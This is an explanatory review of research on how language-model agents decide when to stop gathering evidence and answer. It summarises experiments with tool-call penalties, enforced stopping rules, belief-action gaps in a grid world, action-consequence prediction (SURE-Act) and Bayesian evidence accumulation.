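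A better test deducted 0.05 points for each tool call and gave 1 point for a right answer. Answering after five useless results instead of at the deadline would have saved two calls, or 0.10 points, but the smallest models still waited. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a great deal, answering 98.5% of questions when the tool never worked, though the evidence hardly affected when it answered. It was also right more often than under the enforced rule (66% against 61%), partly because the runs with deductions handled badly formatted replies better.

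The researchers also put the rule in the prompt, telling agents to answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, as GPT-4o did with the confidence thresholds it was given in the abstention study. Claude Haiku 4.5 also partly followed the rule, answering 56.5% of questions when the tool never worked. The other two models often answered early, regardless of their judgments.

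The agents may have judged each result correctly but lost count of the useless ones. In another version, each agent saw its latest judgement and its running count of useless results, and had to weigh continuing against answering. The three smallest models still didn't use the count to decide when to stop, with differences of −0.14 to −0.24. One could say that every prompt gives the agent a new threshold, but a threshold fitted separately to each prompt can't be used to predict the agent's behaviour.

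### Taking the decision out of the agent's hands

In the enforced version, the surrounding program counted the agent's judgements and, after five useless results in a row, allowed it only to give an answer. The positive differences in the table's last row follow from this design, so the improvement in success is more informative. Averaged over all six kinds of tool behaviour, the success rate rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the tool never worked, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 0% to 38%.

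The stopping point also stayed the same when the budget doubled. To check that the agents' judgements mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with random ones, keeping the share of "useless" verdicts the same. The real judgements did better by 1.1 to 2.9 points. But a crude program that labelled a result useless if it shared few words with the question did about as well. The gain therefore came from having a fairly reliable signal and a rule for acting on it, and the agents' own judgement was not essential.

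Like most fixed thresholds, the rule can fail when conditions change. In the main experiment, a tool that failed the first five times never recovered, and the rule's designers knew this although the agents did not. When the researchers let the tool recover after exactly five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without help, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had broken down at the third result. This comparison uses the tool's actual failures because the researchers had not saved most of the model's judgements. The unaided agent was still unreliable at stopping, and ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect. The rule raised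 its success rate with a permanently broken tool from 40% to 51%, but the average gain across all conditions was only 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 100 questions.

### Splitting lost value in a grid world

Zhang and colleagues compared what agents said about results with what they did. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* estimates what an agent believes and what it wants, then tests whether its actions fit the combination. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text. The study covered 3,194 moves.

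The researchers estimated beliefs by training small classifiers to read the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether it had opened the door from the model's internal activity. To estimate values, they looked for a value for each position that would explain the agent's moves. This assumes that the agent tends to move towards what it values.

They then measured how much value the agent lost by not making the best move for its true situation. If $V(s,a)$ is the value of move $a$ in situation $s$, and $E$ is the average over the situations the agent considers possible, the loss from the chosen move $a_t$ is

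$$E\big[\max_a V(s,a)\big] - E\big[V(s,a_t)\big] = R + I,$$

$$R = \max_a E\big[V(s,a)\big] - E\big[V(s,a_t)\big], \qquad I = E\big[\max_a V(s,a)\big] - \max_a E\big[V(s,a)\big].$$

$R$ is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the best move given its beliefs. $I$ is what the agent would gain by knowing its situation for certain.

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two places. Moving left is worth 10 in the first place and 0 in the second, while moving up is worth 6 in the first and 8 in the second. On average, moving up is worth 7 and moving left is worth 5. An agent that knew where it was would average 9. An agent that moves left without knowing therefore loses an average of 4, 2 because it ignored its own beliefs and 2 because it didn't know where it was.

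| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap ($R$) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the situation ($I$) | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The "before" figures come from making the model choose a move without reasoning. Reasoning cut the gap by 43%, while the estimated beliefs became vaguer. In situations the classifiers had not seen in training, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199.

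This suggests that reasoning helps an agent act on what it already knows, but the measures are too weak to establish it. The fitted values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Because the researchers inferred the values from the moves, a better fit also tends to make the gap smaller, which may explain part of the decrease.

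The estimates of belief have a different problem. The agent received the whole grid, with its own position marked, before every move, but the classifiers identified that position exactly only 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. These low rates probably reflect where the classifiers were applied more than what information the model had. When the researchers asked the model about adjacent walls in 15 situations, it answered correctly every time.

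The most direct evidence of a gap between the model's answers and the agent's actions comes from the smallest sample. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked.

### Settling gradually or all at once

Scalena and colleagues found that one sentence usually accounted for most of the rise in a model's confidence on mathematics, logic and science problems. In the grid world, the model settled on a move more gradually. It changed its preferred move 6.0 times on average before reaching its final choice, typically about halfway through its reasoning. The chance that its preferred move would change by the next check fell from 13% early in the reasoning to 2% near the end.

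Both studies used gpt-oss-20b, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. Averaging can't explain it either, because it couldn't turn a single jump into six changes of mind within one decision. The tasks may matter, because a calculation can depend on one step, while choosing a route involves repeated comparisons. The selection of cases may also matter, since Scalena and colleagues kept only reasoning that greatly raised the model's confidence. Measuring the largest single rise in each grid-world decision would make the two studies comparable.

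In the grid world, the model seldom changed its mind because it had corrected a belief. The researchers asked it about the walls, the key and the door as it reasoned. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases did any of these answers switch between correct and incorrect. The model was presumably reconsidering its route rather than learning new facts about the grid.

High confidence did not guarantee commitment either. When the model gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, it still preferred a different move later in 8.9% of cases. Inserting one sentence that recommended the second-favourite move could also change an immediate choice, and did so in 62.5% of the cases where the original move had a probability of at least 95%. Zhou, Rong and Lin's results with misleading hints showed that a model might recover from such a sentence if it could keep reasoning.

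### Running every possible action

An agent's behaviour alone doesn't clearly show what other choices would have achieved, so Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tried the alternatives. They used ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated user and operates tools that can change a simulated environment. At 1,036 decision points, they saved the environment and ran each permitted kind of action from the same state: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. After this one forced turn, the agent carried on as usual.

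The researchers scored each of the 3,115 outcomes as task success minus interaction cost and a penalty for any serious error. They then trained a small model called SURE-Act to predict these consequences and choose the action with the highest predicted score. This method can choose a different action from a confidence threshold even when both use the same probability of success. Suppose an irreversible change has a 70% chance of success, an interaction cost of 0.1 and a 20% chance of a serious error, which carries a penalty of 1. Its expected score is 0.40. If searching first has a 75% chance of success, an interaction cost of 0.25 and a 5% chance of a serious error, its expected score is 0.45. A confidence threshold of 60% would let the agent make the irreversible change, although searching first has the higher expected score.

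In the comparison on saved decision points, Liu and colleagues measured each method against the best policy that always takes the same kind of action. SURE-Act scored 0.0092 higher than this policy. A cost-aware threshold on the agent's stated confidence scored 0.0024 higher, while using stated confidence without the costs scored 0.0111 lower. Perfect choices would have scored 0.1107 higher, so SURE-Act achieved 8% of the possible improvement.

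The advantage of predicting consequences is small and may not extend to other tasks. When the researchers grouped results by type of task, they could not rule out that a confidence rule was just as good. On 89 new types of task, SURE-Act did no better than the best fixed action. Its training data were also unstable, since repeating the trials changed which action came out best at 345 of 725 decision points.

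When the methods controlled whole tasks, SURE-Act scored 0.144 higher on the benchmark than a rule adapted from Calibrate-Then-Act, a method that weighs an agent's uncertainty against the drawbacks of gathering more information. However, the adapted rule took over every decision and mostly asked the user questions, while SURE-Act intervened in only 19% of decisions. SURE-Act permanently returned control to the agent after proposing the same action three times in a row. In another evaluation without that limit, it intervened in 93% of decisions and scored 0.071 lower than the agent did alone. Much of its advantage may therefore come from intervening less. The full Calibrate-Then-Act system might also do better than the single adapted rule.

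SURE-Act also failed a simple test of whether its choices reflected what each action would achieve. In each of 24 matched pairs of tasks, the agent lacked a fact that it could look up in the environment in one version but had to ask the user for in the other. SURE-Act favored looking it up every time, even when only the user knew the fact. It also led to more serious errors than leaving the agent alone.

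### Checking after the answer has turned up

An agent can also keep searching after it has found the answer. In *Track, Rank, Crack*, Liu (2026) designed a prompt called SLEUTH that makes an agent keep structured notes. After every action, the agent lists confirmed facts, ranks possible answers with a confidence level for each, and writes down open questions. It should answer when it has high confidence in one candidate and no questions remain. This is close to the two-condition rule, but adds the requirement that every question be resolved.

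Liu tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without notes on 405 questions that each required a chain of four facts, allowing 20 turns. The agent with notes was right on 65% of the questions it answered, compared with 51% without notes. But the agent with notes ran out of turns more often, on 24.7% of questions compared with 17.8%. In 92% of those unfinished runs, the right answer had already appeared in the conversation.

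Liu tried to make the agent commit by adding an instruction at turn 14 that told it to answer from its notes if it had at least two confirmed facts. The share of unfinished runs fell to 11.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 49.1% to 53.1%. The same instruction hardly helped an agent without notes, whose accuracy rose from 42.0% to 42.2%. An instruction to commit apparently works better when the agent has organised evidence to draw on.

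The figures also suggest that many of these agents were doing more than checking an answer they had settled on, so unnecessary checking seems to explain only part of the delay. The instruction produced answers in a further 13.6% of all runs, but correct answers rose by only 4.0 points. An answer may appear in a retrieved paragraph without the agent recognising it. The two figures don't give an exact rate, because the instruction also cut short some runs that might have ended correctly.

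The timing of the instruction made little difference from turn 10 to turn 14, with accuracy between 52% and 53%. Accuracy fell to 48% when the instruction came at turn 6, before the agent had gathered enough evidence.

### Thresholds built into a network

Designers can avoid relying on instructions by building the threshold into the system. CBGT-Net, a network modeled on brain circuits involved in decisions, adds up evidence for each possible label until one total passes a fixed number, which does not correspond to any particular probability of being right. Ponce, Dayton and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation for Graph-Based Learning in Dynamic Data-Driven Applications Systems*, replaced the totals with probabilities. Their system, B-EAGLe, which is not a language model, classifies graphs (sets of connected points) by examining randomly chosen patches one at a time.

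B-EAGLe multiplies its current probability for each label by the probability that the new patch suggests, then rescales the results to sum to one. It commits to a label once that label's probability reaches 99%. If none has reached 99% after 50 patches, it picks the most probable label. Here, an option is right if it is the true label.

B-EAGLe received handwritten digits as networks of image regions. It typically stopped after 11 patches and classified 98.2% of the digits correctly. On small photographs in the same form, it used about 27 patches and classified 90.1% correctly, compared with 77.2% for the best previous method. But it passed its 99% confidence threshold on 98.4% of those photographs, so if its confidence had been accurate, it would have classified at least about 97% of them correctly.

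Overlapping patches are a likely cause of this overconfidence. As in Wald's test, multiplying the evidence is correct only if the pieces are independent. Suppose there are two possible labels and one patch justifies 60% confidence. If the system counts that same patch as new evidence twelve times, its confidence reaches 99.2%, although the evidence still justifies only 60%.

On two further datasets, where the task was to label individual points, the threshold had almost no effect. B-EAGLe used all 50 patches in 100% of cases on one dataset and 98.6% on the other, then chose whichever label was ahead. It still beat earlier methods on both. Ponce and colleagues did not compare it with a system that simply combines 50 views, so the improvement may come entirely from the number of views rather than the stopping rule.

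### Why agents don't stop on the evidence

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents lack a step that turns accumulated judgements into a decision. Their experiments support this fairly well for the smallest models. Those agents recognised useless results but still didn't stop when they could see the count, and adding the missing step from outside made them more successful. But this account doesn't explain why the fault occurs. A high threshold on confidence in the answer would also keep an agent searching, even if it had integrated the evidence perfectly.

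Prompts clearly explain some of the reluctance to answer. When its tool was broken, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never answered, but it almost always did once the prompt put a price on calls. Prompts were much less successful at making agents stop for the right reason. Enforcement also worked better than a prompt alone in Liu's experiments, where GLM-5 kept the required notes on about 15% of turns when the prompt asked for them. A clearer prompt and a program that rejected incomplete replies raised this to about 99%, and accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 29.9% to 48.9%.

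Mismeasured beliefs are a serious concern in the grid world but less so in the search experiment. The agents' one-word judgements agreed with their written reasoning 87–96% of the time, and using the written judgements gave the same conclusion. The agents' estimates of their chances are less reliable. On a failing source, Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, while Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the value of answering. Llama-3.1-8B also answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering.

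The main findings on search held up on 300 new questions, and three of the models behaved similarly when checking factual claims. Even when the useless results were on-topic, the four open models answered only 2–23% of questions after seeing five of them. Most of the models tested have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the experiments used small libraries and simulated failures. Claude Sonnet 5's partial success suggests that the problem may be smaller in more capable agents.

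The role of training is less clear. Search-R1 had learned to search on the same kind of question, but with a permanently broken tool it used up its actions on 45% of questions and answered from memory after one or two searches on 27%. Its chance of stopping at each step did not rise as the tool stayed broken for longer. With reasoning before each action, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions when the tool never worked, up from 11% without it, but it also answered too early on nearly half of the questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

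Even training that compares the right consequences can produce the wrong preference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one action beats another by 0.9 in 11% of cases and loses by 0.1 in the other 89%. The first action is better by 0.01 on average, but their ranking method, which learns from single trials, favours the one that wins more often. An agent trained this way could keep choosing the action that is worse on average, however much data it had. None of these studies trained an agent with a tool that sometimes broke and a penalty for every call, a setup that would directly reward stopping at the right time.
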